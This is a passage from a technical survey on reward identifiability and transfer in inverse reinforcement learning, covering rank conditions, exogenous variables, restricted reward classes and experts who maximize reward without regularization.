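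But real dynamics have structure, so random laws are a poor guide to them. Rolland and colleagues also tried a grid of 100 cells, where a move went in the chosen direction with probability 1 − α and otherwise to a random neighboring cell. Two experts with α = 0.4 and α = 0.2 passed the test. The true reward varied between cells and included penalties of up to 30 for moving in certain directions, and the method recovered it up to a constant. Changing how reliably moves worked was enough to identify the reward to that degree here, even though the map stayed the same.

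These results assume that the observer knows the policies and the transition laws exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the observer knows the experts' policies only approximately, the learned reward can transfer badly even when the pair of environments passes the rank test. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can also change the rank.

### Transfer to one target

Often the observer needs the reward for only one target, with law P₃ and discount factor γ₃. With two experts, the differences between fitting rewards fill U₁ ∩ U₂, so the general criterion for exact transfer becomes

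U₁ ∩ U₂ ⊆ U₃

Theorem 11 of Rolland and colleagues expresses this as a comparison of two ranks. The matrix M₁₂₃ has 3n columns and two rows of blocks for each action:

[ I − γ₁P₁(a), I − γ₂P₂(a), 0 ]

[ I − γ₁P₁(a), 0, I − γ₃P₃(a) ]

Transfer is exact if and only if

rank M₁₂ = rank M₁₂₃ − n

Counting dimensions shows that the two conditions are equivalent. The rank of M₁₂ is 2n − dim(U₁ ∩ U₂), and likewise the rank of M₁₂₃ is 3n − dim(U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ U₃). The rank equation therefore holds exactly when the two intersections have equal dimension. Since the first contains the second, this makes them the same space, so U₁ ∩ U₂ lies inside U₃. An expert in the target would then tell the observer nothing new about the reward.

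With a single expert, the two subspaces had to be equal, and the expert's behavior could not change. With two experts, the intersection U₁ ∩ U₂ is usually smaller than either subspace, and U₃ can contain it without equaling U₁ or U₂. The optimal behavior in the target environment may then be one that neither expert has shown, and the observer can still predict it exactly.

### Variables that the agent cannot influence

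Rolland and colleagues prove in their Corollary 6 that if the state includes an exogenous variable, no number of experts is enough to fully identify the reward. An exogenous variable's next value depends only on its current value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. Weather, customer demand and stock prices are common examples.

Call the variable e, let Q be the matrix of its transition probabilities, and take any reward g(e) that depends on e alone. Setting v = (I − γQ)^(-1) g gives

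v(e) − γ E[v(e') | e] = g(e)

whatever the agent does. So every function of e is a shaping term in every environment where e is exogenous, even if Q differs between those environments. If e has m possible values, the ambiguity has dimension at least m however many experts the observer watches.

This ambiguity is often harmless. If e is also exogenous in the target, the same calculation shows that g(e) is a shaping term there too and does not affect the optimal policy. A reward known up to a function of e therefore transfers exactly to every target in which e remains exogenous, even if all other parts of the dynamics change.

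For example, suppose the two environments with "stay" and "switch" also have weather, which is the same as the day before with probability 0.8 and doesn't affect what the buttons do. There are now four states, so identification requires rank 7. The rank is 6, and only an arbitrary function of the weather is left undetermined. The observer can predict the agent's behavior in any new environment with these states and actions, as long as the agent still can't influence the weather.

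If the weather is instead a fair coin toss each day, the rank falls to 5. The additional ambiguity is a bonus for being in state 1 on rainy days and an equal penalty for being there on sunny days. The agent chooses where to be tomorrow before it knows tomorrow's weather, so the bonus and penalty cancel on average and never affect its choice. They would not cancel in a rainier climate, so this part of the ambiguity matters for transfer, and an expert in such a climate would remove it.

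Rolland and colleagues observed this effect in a grid world with wind. Each of the 400 states combined the agent's cell with one of four wind directions. At each step the wind pushed the agent one extra cell, and a new wind direction was drawn at random. The experts' environments differed only in the probability of each direction. Adding experts reduced the ambiguity until there were four, and further experts made no difference. With four experts, the reward was still not identified, but it transferred exactly to new wind distributions. Under a distribution that no expert had faced, the policy trained on the recovered reward matched the policy trained on the true one. Rolland and colleagues conjectured that the number four was linked to the number of wind directions.

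A short argument supports the conjecture, at least if the wind recorded in the state is the one that pushes the agent on its next move. The agent chooses before it knows the following wind, so its choices depend only on the average value of each cell over the possible winds. Each cell has four values, one for each wind direction, and each expert provides information about their average weighted by that expert's wind probabilities. Four experts with linearly independent wind distributions therefore determine the average under any fifth distribution. The ambiguity has 400 dimensions with one expert, 301 with two, 202 with three, and 103 with four or more. The remaining ambiguity consists of a potential for each cell plus a value for each wind direction. Neither matters if only the wind distribution changes, but the potentials would matter if a wall were added to the grid.

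Their other test used a standard model of corporate investment, in which a firm chooses how much to invest given its capital and a fluctuating productivity level that it cannot influence. With 20 levels of each, the model has 400 states, and identification requires rank 799. Two experts who faced productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 gave a rank of only 552, which leaves 248 dimensions undetermined. Functions of productivity account for 20 of these. The other 228 involve the firm's capital, which responds to investment in the same way in both environments. The transfer test still succeeded for a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the learned reward gave the correct investment policy there.

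In both experiments, the predictions were exact even though the reward was not identified, so the observer would have learned little by checking for identification.

### Experts who differ only in patience

The two experts can also act under the same transition law with different discount factors. Suppose w₁ and w₂ give the same shaping term. Rearranging the equation gives

w₁ − w₂ = P(a)(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂) for every action a

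The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the function u = γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ must have the same expected value at the next step whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions have this property, then w₁ and w₂ are constant, and the experts' behavior determines the reward up to a constant. If a non-constant u has this property, we can solve for w₁ and w₂ and obtain a non-constant shared shaping term.

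Corollary 5 of Rolland and colleagues states this as a rank condition: the matrices P(a₁) − P(a), stacked for all actions a other than a₁, must have rank n − 1. This means that for every non-constant function of the next state, the agent's choice of action must change the function's expected value in at least one state. The 100-cell grid meets this condition. So does the environment with "stay" and "switch", where a patient and an impatient expert would be enough to identify the reward under the same dynamics.

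A single expert with a deadline can provide similar information. With one step left, the agent considers only the immediate reward and the final payoff, but with two steps left it also considers what it can do from the next state. Its behavior therefore changes as the deadline approaches, much as it would if its patience changed. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this identifies the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows the final payoff. For example, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough in a deterministic environment where the agent can stand still in its starting state and can reach every state within d moves. However, the observer needs to see many runs, because each one shows the agent only once at each distance from the deadline.

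Observing experts with two levels of patience may be enough to predict behavior at a third level, γ₃, even when it is not enough to identify the reward. Corollary 12 of Rolland and colleagues shows that this works for every γ₃ between 0 and 1 if some action a₀ commutes with every other action a, so that P(a₀)P(a) = P(a)P(a₀). In other words, taking a₀ and then a leads to the same distribution over states as taking them in the opposite order. An action that leaves the state unchanged always commutes with the others.

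There is a short proof. Let f be a difference between two rewards that fit both experts, and let f(a) be the list of its values for action a. Then f(a) = (I − γᵢP(a))wᵢ for i = 1 and i = 2. Because P(a₀) and P(a) commute, the equation

(I − γP(a)) f(a₀) = (I − γP(a₀)) f(a)

holds at γ = γ₁ and at γ = γ₂. Each side is a linear function of γ, and two linear functions that agree at two points agree everywhere. The equation therefore also holds at γ₃. If we now set w₃ = (I − γ₃P(a₀))^(-1) f(a₀), the equation gives f(a) = (I − γ₃P(a))w₃ for every action. So f is a shaping term at the new discount factor and does not affect behavior there.

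Commuting is sufficient but not necessary. Moves on a bounded grid don't quite commute, since a move into the edge has no effect, yet in the windy grid two discount factors were enough to predict behavior at a third. Some condition is still necessary, as an example from Rolland and colleagues shows. It has three states and two actions that do not commute. Both actions have the same probability of leading to the third state: 0.3, 0.2 or 0.5, depending on where the agent starts. The agent's choice therefore doesn't affect its chance of reaching that state on the next step, though it can affect the chance on later steps. Two discount factors give rank 4, but identification requires rank 5, so one non-constant direction of the reward remains undetermined.

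A reward in this direction assigns different values to the two actions. Later consequences cancel the difference exactly at the two observed discount factors, but not at any third one. Exact transfer would require the three-environment matrix to have rank 7, but its rank is 8. Since 8 is the highest rank possible with three states and three environments, observing an expert with a third discount factor would identify the reward completely.

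### From one target to every transition law

If one learned reward has to work in several targets, the difference between any two rewards that fit the demonstrations must lie in the shaping subspace of every target. The observer can therefore accept less ambiguity as the targets become more numerous and varied. If the targets form a full-dimensional set, which contains some transition law and all laws close to it, the rewards may differ only by a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this for neighborhoods of the source law, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restate it for sets that need not include the source.

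The proof finds two laws in the neighborhood whose shaping subspaces have only the constants in common. It starts with two special laws that may be far from the source. Arrange the n states in a row. Under one law, action a leaves the agent in place, while action b moves it one state to the right, or leaves it in place if it is already at the end. Under the other law, the two actions swap roles. If D is the transition matrix for moving right, functions w₁ and w₂ that give the same shaping term must satisfy

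(1 − γ)w₁ = (I − γD)w₂

(I − γD)w₁ = (1 − γ)w₂

Adding the equations gives ((2 − γ)I − γD)(w₁ − w₂) = 0. The matrix is invertible because 2 − γ is greater than γ, so w₁ = w₂. For γ above zero, the first equation then reduces to w₁ = Dw₁, so each state has the same value as its right-hand neighbor and w₁ is constant. Further actions only add equations, so they can't enlarge the intersection.

Mixing a small share ε of each of the two laws into the source law brings both close to the source. At ε = 1, the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, so it contains a square block of that size with a nonzero determinant. This determinant is a polynomial in ε, so it is zero at only finitely many values of ε. The two mixed laws therefore still have only the constants in common for arbitrarily small values of ε. For these values, a reward that transfers exactly to both mixed laws can differ from the true reward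 only by a constant.

This is consistent with the grid world, where the reward transferred exactly to new wind distributions without being identified, because the laws under which the wind ignores the agent do not form a full-dimensional set. Each of these laws has others arbitrarily close to it under which the agent's actions slightly change the chance of a north wind. Under those nearby laws, a preference for north wind would affect behavior, and the experts provide no information about that preference. The reward therefore transfers exactly to a large family of targets, but not to a complete neighborhood of any of them.

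The requirements become stricter as the set of targets grows:

| Where the reward must work | Ambiguity compatible with exact transfer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Any shaping term of that target | Investment with a productivity shock of 0.6 |
| A structured family | Only shaping terms common to the whole family | All wind distributions on the same grid |
| An open neighborhood of one law | Only constants | A robot whose dynamics may drift slightly in any direction |
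| All transition laws | Only constants | Any environment with the same states and actions |

The last two rows have the same requirement, so a reward that transfers exactly to every law in a tiny neighborhood also transfers to all laws. Even two targets can impose the same requirement as all laws if their shaping subspaces share only the constants.

The table applies to rewards that depend on the state and action. If the reward may also depend on the state reached, the 2023 proof does not carry over directly, and two experts are never enough for transfer to all laws. Such a reward has n²k unknown numbers. Shaping of the form v(s) − γv(s') does not change optimal behavior under any law, so the observer can leave n of these numbers undetermined. Each expert's policy supplies n(k − 1) numbers. The observer therefore needs at least (nk − 1)/(k − 1) experts, which is more than the number of states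 when there are two or more states.

Regret may still be small in a target that narrowly fails the condition for exact transfer. If the agent gains only a slight influence over the wind, then for any particular learned reward the regret tends to zero as that influence does. But no single bound on the regret holds for every reward that fits the experts' behavior. Some of these rewards give a north wind such a high value that even a tiny influence over it would outweigh everything else. An agent trained on such a reward would try to change the wind and neglect the actual task. An observer who expects the target to depart slightly from the assumed structure therefore needs some reason to rule out very large rewards for things that the experts could not control.

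## How does restricting the form of the reward change the conditions?

A reward learned from one expert can transfer to a wider range of dynamics if we know something about its form. For instance, knowing that the reward depends only on the state rules out most of the rewards that fit the expert's demonstrations.

Take a reward class R that is linear, meaning that sums and multiples of its members also belong to it, and assume that it contains the true reward. Two members of R that fit the same expert differ by a shaping term, and this term must itself lie in R. The criterion for exact transfer from P to P' therefore becomes

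U_P ∩ R ⊆ U_P'

When the reward is restricted to R, shaping terms outside R no longer matter. If U_P ∩ R contains only constants, a reward learned from one expert transfers to every transition law, including laws under which the expert would behave quite differently.

A simple example is the economists' usual normalization, which sets the reward for a reference action J to zero in every state. Only a zero shaping term meets this requirement, so one expert identifies the reward exactly. Kang calls the assumption a normalization and not a restriction because, for any policy, the class contains a reward that fits it. For the same reason, the data can never disprove the assumption.

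In the environment with "stay" and "switch" buttons, the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Suppose the observer wrongly sets the reward for "stay" to zero in both states. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the only reward that then fits the expert's behavior is 9 for pressing "switch" in state 0 and −9 in state 1. If the buttons swap effects, "switch" leaves the agent in place, so an agent with this reward goes to state 0 and presses "switch" there almost forever. It does worse than an agent that copies the expert's button presses.

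### Rewards that depend only on the state

For a state-only reward, a shaping term stays in the class only if v(s) − γ E[v(s')] is the same for every action. Only the second part involves the action, so for γ above zero the condition is

(P_a − P_J)v = 0 for every action a

Corollary 3 of *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* states that one expert identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if constant functions v are the only solutions of (P_a − P_J)v = 0 for all actions a other than J. Equivalently, the matrices P_a − P_J, stacked over those actions, have rank n − 1. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is also the condition for two experts who differ only in their discount factors to identify an unrestricted reward.

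The "stay" and "switch" environment satisfies the rank condition because the difference between its two transition matrices has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and so has rank 1. The expert's log-probabilities for the two buttons differ by 0.9. This must equal 0.9 times the difference in value between the states, so the value of state 1 is 1 higher than that of state 0. Substituting this into the representation theorem gives a reward that is also 1 higher in state 1. Unlike the unrestricted reward, this learned reward still yields optimal behavior after the buttons are swapped.

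The test can fail even when the agent has a wide choice of moves. For example, a robot on a checkerboard that must move to a neighboring square at every step will alternate between black and white whatever it chooses. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on black squares and −1.11 on white ones never affects its choices, because each gain on black cancels the discounted loss on the next white square. If the robot later becomes able to stand still, the same reward will make it stop on a black square and collect 1 at every step. This ambiguity would not have arisen if the observer had watched a robot that could already stand still.

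The data can sometimes show that no state-only reward is correct. By Theorem 5 of the same paper, one fits the expert exactly when some function v solves

λ(log π_a − log π_J) = γ(P_a − P_J)v for every action a

With 100 states and 4 actions, this gives 300 equations in at most 99 effective unknowns, so the equations have no exact solution for most policies. In that case, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution, which gives a reward that depends on the action as little as possible, in a certain sense.

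Passing this test does not prove that the true reward is state-only, because adding any shaping term to a state-only reward leaves the policy unchanged. For example, an expert in the two-button environment might not care about the states and just like pressing certain buttons, with a true reward of log π. The observer finds a state-only reward that fits perfectly and concludes that the expert wants to be in state 1. After the buttons swap effects, the expert would keep pressing the same ones, but the observer predicts that the expert will switch. The transfer regret is about 3.8, exactly the same as when an observer makes the reverse mistake and uses log π for an expert who wants to be in state 1.

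### The decomposability condition and its revision

Fu and colleagues had earlier given a different condition for state-only rewards in their theory of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They call two states linked if the agent can reach both from some third state in one step. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. A transition law is decomposable if all states are linked. Their Theorem 5.1 states that under a decomposable law, a state-only reward that fits the expert is correct up to a constant and so works under all dynamics. They also argue for a converse, that if the true reward is state-only, any reward that works under all dynamics must be state-only too.

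The argument for Theorem 5.1 is short when the dynamics are deterministic. Each action in a state s leads to one next state, and the expected value of v at the next step can't depend on the action, so v is equal at all the next states the agent can reach from s. This equality extends through the links to every state, so v is constant.

With random transitions, only the averages of v have to be equal, and the proof fails. Suppose an agent holds 0, 1 or 2 coins. At each step it can choose a safe option that leaves it with 1 coin, or a gamble that leaves it with 0 or 2 coins with equal probability. The agent can reach all three states from any state, so the law is decomposable. But both options give 1 coin on average, so an agent who values each coin equally, one who dislikes each coin equally, and one who doesn't care about coins will all choose each option half the time. If the chance of winning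 the gamble rises to 0.6, then with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1 the first agent gambles with probability 0.54 and the second with probability 0.46, and the observer can't know which to expect. The exact test detects the problem, since the stacked matrix has rank 1 and identification requires rank 2.

Corollary 4 of Cao and colleagues corrects the condition by showing that decomposability is necessary and sufficient if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state distributions as it has possible next states. In the second case, the actions in a state give enough equations to make v equal at all the next states. The corollary doesn't cover the coin game, which has three possible next states and only two actions.

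Corollary 3 can still apply when this requirement isn't met, because equations from different states can be combined. Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward in random environments with 16 states but only 4 actions. Each state gives three equations, and the 48 equations together will normally have rank 15, which is all that Corollary 3 requires.

Kang also argues that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning may have no exact fit when transitions are random. The algorithm fits a score equal to a state reward plus the discounted potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current state. At the ideal solution, this score equals log π(a|s), which doesn't depend on the next state. But with random transitions, the score usually does. Kang concludes that the original guarantee needs a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, linked states that the demonstrations cover, and training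 that reaches the exact solution.

A more recent proposal replaces decomposability with a single rank. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, average the transition matrices of the actions, weighted by the expert's policy, to get one matrix P̄. Their Theorem 1 says that as γ approaches 1, a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics if

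rank(P̄ − I) = n − 1

and they describe the condition as both necessary and sufficient. It is neither.

Their proof starts from the correct equation, in which the error b(s) in the learned reward equals γ E[f(s')] − f(s) for every action, where f is an unknown function of the state. It then averages over actions, which discards the comparison between actions that Corollary 3 relies on and leaves (γP̄ − I)f = b. For any γ below 1, the matrix γP̄ − I is invertible, so its rank is n and every error b has a matching f. In the limit γ = 1, a rank of n − 1 means that b determines f up to a constant. The theorem needs b itself to be constant, which doesn't follow.

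The coin game shows that the condition is not sufficient. If the expert picks each option half the time, every row of the averaged matrix P̄ is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), so P̄ − I has the required rank of 2, but the observer still can't tell whether the expert likes coins.

The condition is not necessary, as an example with three states shows. An agent in a hall can wait or go through a one-way door into the left or right room, where it then stays. The observer can infer the relative values of all three states from the agent's choices in the hall, and the stacked matrix has rank 2, so a state-only reward can be identified up to a constant. But P̄ − I has rank 1. In general, its rank is n minus the number of separate groups of states in which the agent can end up for good, and here each room is one such group. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses environments that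 are decomposable but fail the new rank condition, and concludes that the algorithm can't extract a transferable reward from them. This conclusion is wrong, because the hall is such an environment and its dynamics are deterministic, so the original theorem applies.

Zhang and colleagues then ask how often their condition holds when there are many states and the transition law is unknown. They draw each row of P̄ uniformly from all probability distributions over the states. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches different directions, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero. As n grows, P̄ − I has one singular value equal to zero, and with high probability the others lie within about n^(−1/4) of 1, so its rank is n − 1. The result still holds if obstacles rule out some transitions from a few states. Zhang and colleagues infer that poor transfer in practice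 comes from the training algorithm rather than the environment, and they report better transfer when they use one algorithm to learn the reward and another to train the new policy.

Transfer depends on the difference between two actions' transition matrices, whereas the random-matrix result, though correct, concerns P̄ − I. Each entry of a random P̄ is about 1/n, so P̄ − I is close to −I in almost every direction. If we draw two actions' matrices independently in the same way, their difference almost certainly has rank n − 1, but its largest singular value is only about 2.8/√n, or 0.09 with 900 states. At λ = 1, an error in the expert's estimated log-probabilities would typically grow more than tenfold when the observer converts it into values. Large random environments therefore pass the exact test, but only barely. Real environments differ from these random ones because an agent can usually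 reach only a few neighboring states in one step.

### Linear combinations of features

A more flexible class consists of rewards of the form r(s,a) = w·f(s,a), where f lists d known features, such as speed or fuel use, and the weights w are unknown. Theorem 7 of Rolland and colleagues covers two experts and linearly independent features. Its test uses the matrix for identification from two experts, with d columns added for the features. If some combination of the features is constant, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the expanded matrix has rank 2n + d − 1. If no combination is constant, a rank of 2n + d identifies the reward exactly. This is because, as before, the rank equals 2n + d minus the dimension of the set of shaping terms that both environments share and the features can express.

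The same count works for one expert. For each action, form the block

[ I − γP_a, F_a ]

where F_a has a row of d features for each state, and stack the blocks. The rank is n + d − dim(U_P ∩ R), so the targets are n + d − 1 with a constant among the combinations and n + d without one. The matrix has only nk rows for k actions. If no combination is constant, one expert can therefore identify at most n(k − 1) weights, which is the number of independent probabilities in its policy. State-only rewards are the special case with one feature for each state.

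Suppose the reward in the two-button environment is a weighted sum of two features: being in state 1 and pressing "switch". The combined matrix has rank 4, which is full rank for two states and two features, so one expert reveals both weights. The weight on pressing "switch" is the log-probability of "switch" minus that of "stay", averaged over the two states. The value of reaching state 1 raises this difference in state 0 and lowers it by the same amount in state 1, so averaging cancels that value out.

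In the model of corporate investment, demonstrations from two experts left 248 dimensions of an unrestricted reward undetermined. With a reward built from features, Rolland and colleagues obtain a matrix rank of 803. The two experts' value functions account for 800 columns, so the demonstrations determine three independent combinations of the feature weights. This is enough to completely identify a reward with three features and no constant combination of them, even though productivity is exogenous and no number of experts could identify an unrestricted reward.

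A short list of features gives a strong guarantee but is more likely to leave out something the expert cares about. A poor fit can expose the omission if there are fewer features than independent probabilities in the policy. In the two-button example there are as many features as independent probabilities, so every possible policy has some choice of weights that explains it. An expert who just likes pressing certain buttons would again look like one who wants to be in state 1.

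### Fixed costs and measured profits

Economists often split the payoff into two parts. Write x for the part of the state that the agent controls, such as whether a firm is already in the market, and e for an exogenous part, such as demand. Kalouptsidi and colleagues study payoffs of the form

r(a,x,e) = θ₀(a,x) + Z(a,e) θ₁(a,x)

Here Z is a known quantity, such as operating profit at each level of demand, and θ₁ measures how strongly the agent responds to it. The term θ₀ includes entry costs, fixed costs and resale values, which don't depend on demand.

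Their Proposition 7 shows that the data identify θ₁ but not θ₀, if e takes at least three values and varies enough to affect the two actions differently. With two actions, each x has two unknown responses. Comparing behavior at two levels of demand removes θ₀ and gives one equation for each x, so finding both responses requires two comparisons, and therefore three levels. Z must also differ between the actions, because if a firm earned the same profit whatever it did, its behavior would not reveal how much it valued profit.

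The remaining ambiguity lies entirely in θ₀, so it consists of shaping terms that don't involve e. Such a term must come from a potential v(x) that doesn't involve e either, because the value of a stream of payoffs unaffected by demand is itself unaffected by demand. This explains two parts of Proposition 8:

- If only the law of e changes, the terms v(x) − γ E[v(x')] stay the same, so the data identify the new behavior.
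- If the law of x changes, the data identify the new behavior if and only if (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)^(-1) stays the same for every action, where the matrices now describe the transitions of x alone.

The second condition is the strict one for unrestricted rewards, applied to a smaller state space.

Suppose a firm with discount factor γ = 0.95 decides each year whether to be in a market. If its resale value on leaving rises by 100, its cost of entry by 95, and its yearly profit from staying in by 5, its behavior doesn't change, because 95 today is worth the same as 100 next year. We therefore can't tell the original payoffs from the new ones by observing the firm, but both predict the same response to more volatile demand, because this equivalence doesn't depend on demand.

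Now suppose a planning rule makes one in five attempts to enter fail, and a firm pays the entry cost either way. Under the second set of payoffs, an attempt costs 95 more but brings back only 0.8 × 95 = 76 more on average, so the second model now predicts less entry than the first.

The restriction also makes it possible to predict some welfare effects of a change in dynamics from one expert's behavior, which is never possible when the reward is unrestricted. If only the law of e changes, two models that fit the data give values that differ by the same v(x) before and after the change. This difference cancels, so both models predict the same gain or loss for the agent.

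All this requires that θ₀ not depend on e, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite evidence from shipping that a vessel's scrap value varies dramatically with market conditions. Suppose that a boom occurs each year with probability 0.5 and adds 100 to the restricted model's payoffs, both to the firm's resale value if it leaves and to its profit if it stays. A firm already in the market gains this 100 whatever it does, so the gain doesn't affect its choice that year. But the prospect of a boom next year makes being in the market worth 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 more. If being in the market also costs an extra 47.5 each year, whether the firm enters or stays, the two effects cancel, and the restricted model fits the firm's behavior as well as before. If the probability of a boom fell to 0.2, the prospect would be worth only 19, while the extra cost would still be 47.5. The firm would then enter less often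 than the restricted model predicts.

### Rewards that depend on the state reached

Allowing the reward to depend on the next state as well, r(s,a,s'), enlarges the class and makes transfer harder. With one expert, exact transfer then requires the dynamics not to change at all. If they do change, transfer can fail badly. Theorem 4.2 of *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that, for any numbers L(s,a), some reward fits the source exactly and has an expected value of L(s,a) in the target for every state and action whose next-state probabilities have changed.

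For example, if an action leads to x or y with probability 0.5 each, rewards of 500 for x and −500 for y average to zero.

If the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, the same reward averages to 100.

We can get any average, positive or negative, by replacing 500 with another number, and the general proof works the same way. Better data from the source doesn't help. The theorem still applies if the observer knows the exact value Q(s,a) of every action, because Q depends on the reward only through its average over next states.

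Limiting the size of the reward does help. If no reward can exceed 10 in absolute value, moving 0.1 of probability from y to x changes the average reward by at most 2.

One expert is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the next state, up to a constant, under the same condition as for a reward that depends only on the current state. Suppose two next-state rewards both fit the expert, and let ρ(s') be their difference. Then P_a ρ = v − γP_a v for some v and every action a. Setting u = ρ + γv gives P_a u = v, so the expected value of u is the same for every action. If the environment passes the rank test for state-only rewards, u must be constant, and so v and ρ are constant too.

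The usual form r(s,a), in which reward depends only on the state and action, is also a restriction, and it can be wrong. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a glass unbroken, and it succeeds nine times in ten. If the state doesn't record whether the glass broke, an observer who assumes a state-action reward will assign the delivery a reward of 0.9. On a rougher floor, where half the glasses break, the expected reward falls to 0.5, but the learned reward is still 0.9. Adding the glass's condition to the state would fix this, if the observer has data on it.

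## What changes when the expert or the new agent maximizes reward without regularization?

The conditions for exact transfer assume that both the expert and the new agent are soft-optimal, meaning that they maximize reward plus an entropy bonus. If the expert maximizes reward alone, its demonstrations provide much less information about the reward. Transfer is easier when the new agent maximizes reward alone, because small errors in the learned reward often leave its best actions unchanged.

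### A plainly optimal expert

If an expert maximizes reward and takes one action in each state, the observer learns that no other action is better, but not how much worse the others are. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, write the rewards that fit such an expert as

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ E[v(s') | s,a] − ζ(s,a)

Here v is the expert's value function, which can be any function of states. ζ(s,a) is the loss from taking a once and then following the expert, so it is zero for the expert's action and can be any nonnegative number for the others. For a soft-optimal expert, the last term was λ log π(a|s), which the data determine, but without regularization the observer knows only its sign. With n states and k actions, the set of rewards that fit the data therefore has nk dimensions instead of n.

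These rewards form a cone, since adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the cone geometrically. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, and a deterministic expert is at one of its corners. We can change the reward in many directions before another corner becomes better. A soft-optimal expert who tries every action is inside the polytope, where any change to the reward other than a shaping term moves the optimum.

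Setting v and ζ to zero gives the zero reward, so the cone contains it. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) points out that this reward fits any expert. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so an agent trained on it may follow even the worst policy under the true reward. No useful guarantee can therefore cover every reward in the cone.

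Fixing the scale of the reward doesn't rule out a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be nonnegative and sum to one, which excludes the zero reward but allows a constant one. They also combine several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on how far it falls short of the best return. The constant reward meets these limits too, because no policy falls short under it.

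Requiring the expert's action to be strictly best is also not enough. A reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for everything else meets this requirement, but an agent that maximizes it just copies the expert. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, average the rewards in a bounded part of the cone and get the same reward, up to rescaling, in the states the expert visits. When they reversed the direction of every move in a 10 × 10 grid, the resulting agent tended to repeat the demonstrated actions, even though these now led the opposite way.

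Observing experts who maximize reward without regularization in more environments shrinks the cone of rewards that fit the data, but never identifies the reward up to a constant, unlike observing soft-optimal experts. If the true reward makes each expert's actions strictly best, every reward close enough to it does too, and so also fits the data.

### Why steep regularization makes the difference

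Identifying the reward relies on the entropy bonus being steep, meaning that its gradient grows without bound as any action's probability approaches zero. The bonus's slope with respect to an action's probability p is −λ(log p + 1), which becomes arbitrarily large near p = 0. Raising an action's probability slightly above zero therefore always improves the objective, however bad the action is, so the expert gives every action positive probability. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must then leave the objective unchanged to first order. This gives an equation for every pair of actions, whereas maximizing reward without regularization gives only inequalities.

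If the regularizer isn't steep, an observer may be unable to recover the exact difference in reward between two actions, even in a one-step choice. Suppose action a pays g more than action b, with g ≥ 0. With an entropy bonus, the expert chooses a with probability 1/(1 + exp(−g/λ)), so the observer can calculate g from the probability. With a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared probabilities instead (equivalent to sparse Tsallis entropy), the expert chooses a with probability 1/2 + g/(2λ) when g < λ, and always chooses a when g ≥ λ. If the expert always chooses a, the observer learns only that g is at least λ.

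Even with entropy regularization, large differences are hard to see in practice. When g = 10λ, the expert chooses b about once in 22,000 choices, so in any realistic record a low-temperature expert can look as if it maximizes reward without regularization.

The soft-optimal model cannot explain a plainly optimal expert, because log π is minus infinity for actions the expert never takes. It therefore fails the requirement in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robust behavioral model be able to explain any behavior the expert might show. An algorithm can avoid the infinity by setting a floor on the estimated probabilities, as Lazzati and Metelli do in their estimator for soft-optimal experts. But for a plainly optimal expert, the floor then determines the reward. At λ = 1, a floor of 0.01 gives untried actions a penalty of 4.6, and a floor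 of 0.001 gives them 6.9, whatever the expert's actual preferences.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound regret from below and above by the distance between two rewards, ignoring shaping terms. Only the upper bound still holds without regularization, because the lower bound depends on steepness (their Remark 3.14). The lower bound implies that if the expert is nearly optimal for the learned reward, that reward is close to the true one. Without steepness, the zero reward is a counterexample, since the expert is perfectly optimal for it however far away the true reward is.

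The upper bound, which leads from reward to behavior in the target, survives in a weaker form for any regularizer, including none. In terms of total discounted reward, it becomes

transfer regret ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ)

where δ is the largest error in any entry of the learned reward, after subtracting the target shaping term that makes this error smallest. The proof is short. Removing a shaping term doesn't affect how policies compare. The remaining error changes any policy's total by at most δ/(1 − γ), so choosing the best policy for the wrong reward costs at most twice that.

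### The assumption of nested reward sets

To get a guarantee for experts who maximize reward without regularization, Metelli and colleagues assume that every reward that fits the expert in the source also fits the policy the expert would follow in the target (Assumption 4.1). This means the target's cone contains the source's. They consider the assumption unavoidable in their setting, where the observer sees one expert in one environment and can't judge how bad the untried actions are.

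Their bound concerns an observer who has to estimate both the expert's policy and the source dynamics. Take a reward r that fits the true expert, and write it in terms of v and ζ. Theorem 3.1 says that the estimated cone contains a reward r̂ such that, for every state and action,

|r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| ≤ ζ(s,a) · 1[a wrongly attributed to the expert] + γ |E[v(s')] − Ê[v(s')]|

The first term is the loss from mistaking a bad action for one the expert takes. It disappears once the observer has identified one of the expert's actions in each state. The second term measures the error in the expected value of the next state caused by errors in the estimated transition law, where Ê is the expectation under the estimated law.

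If δ is now the largest value of the right-hand side, their Lemmas 4.1 and 4.2 together imply that an agent optimizing r̂ in a target with discount factor γ' loses at most

2δ/(1 − γ')²

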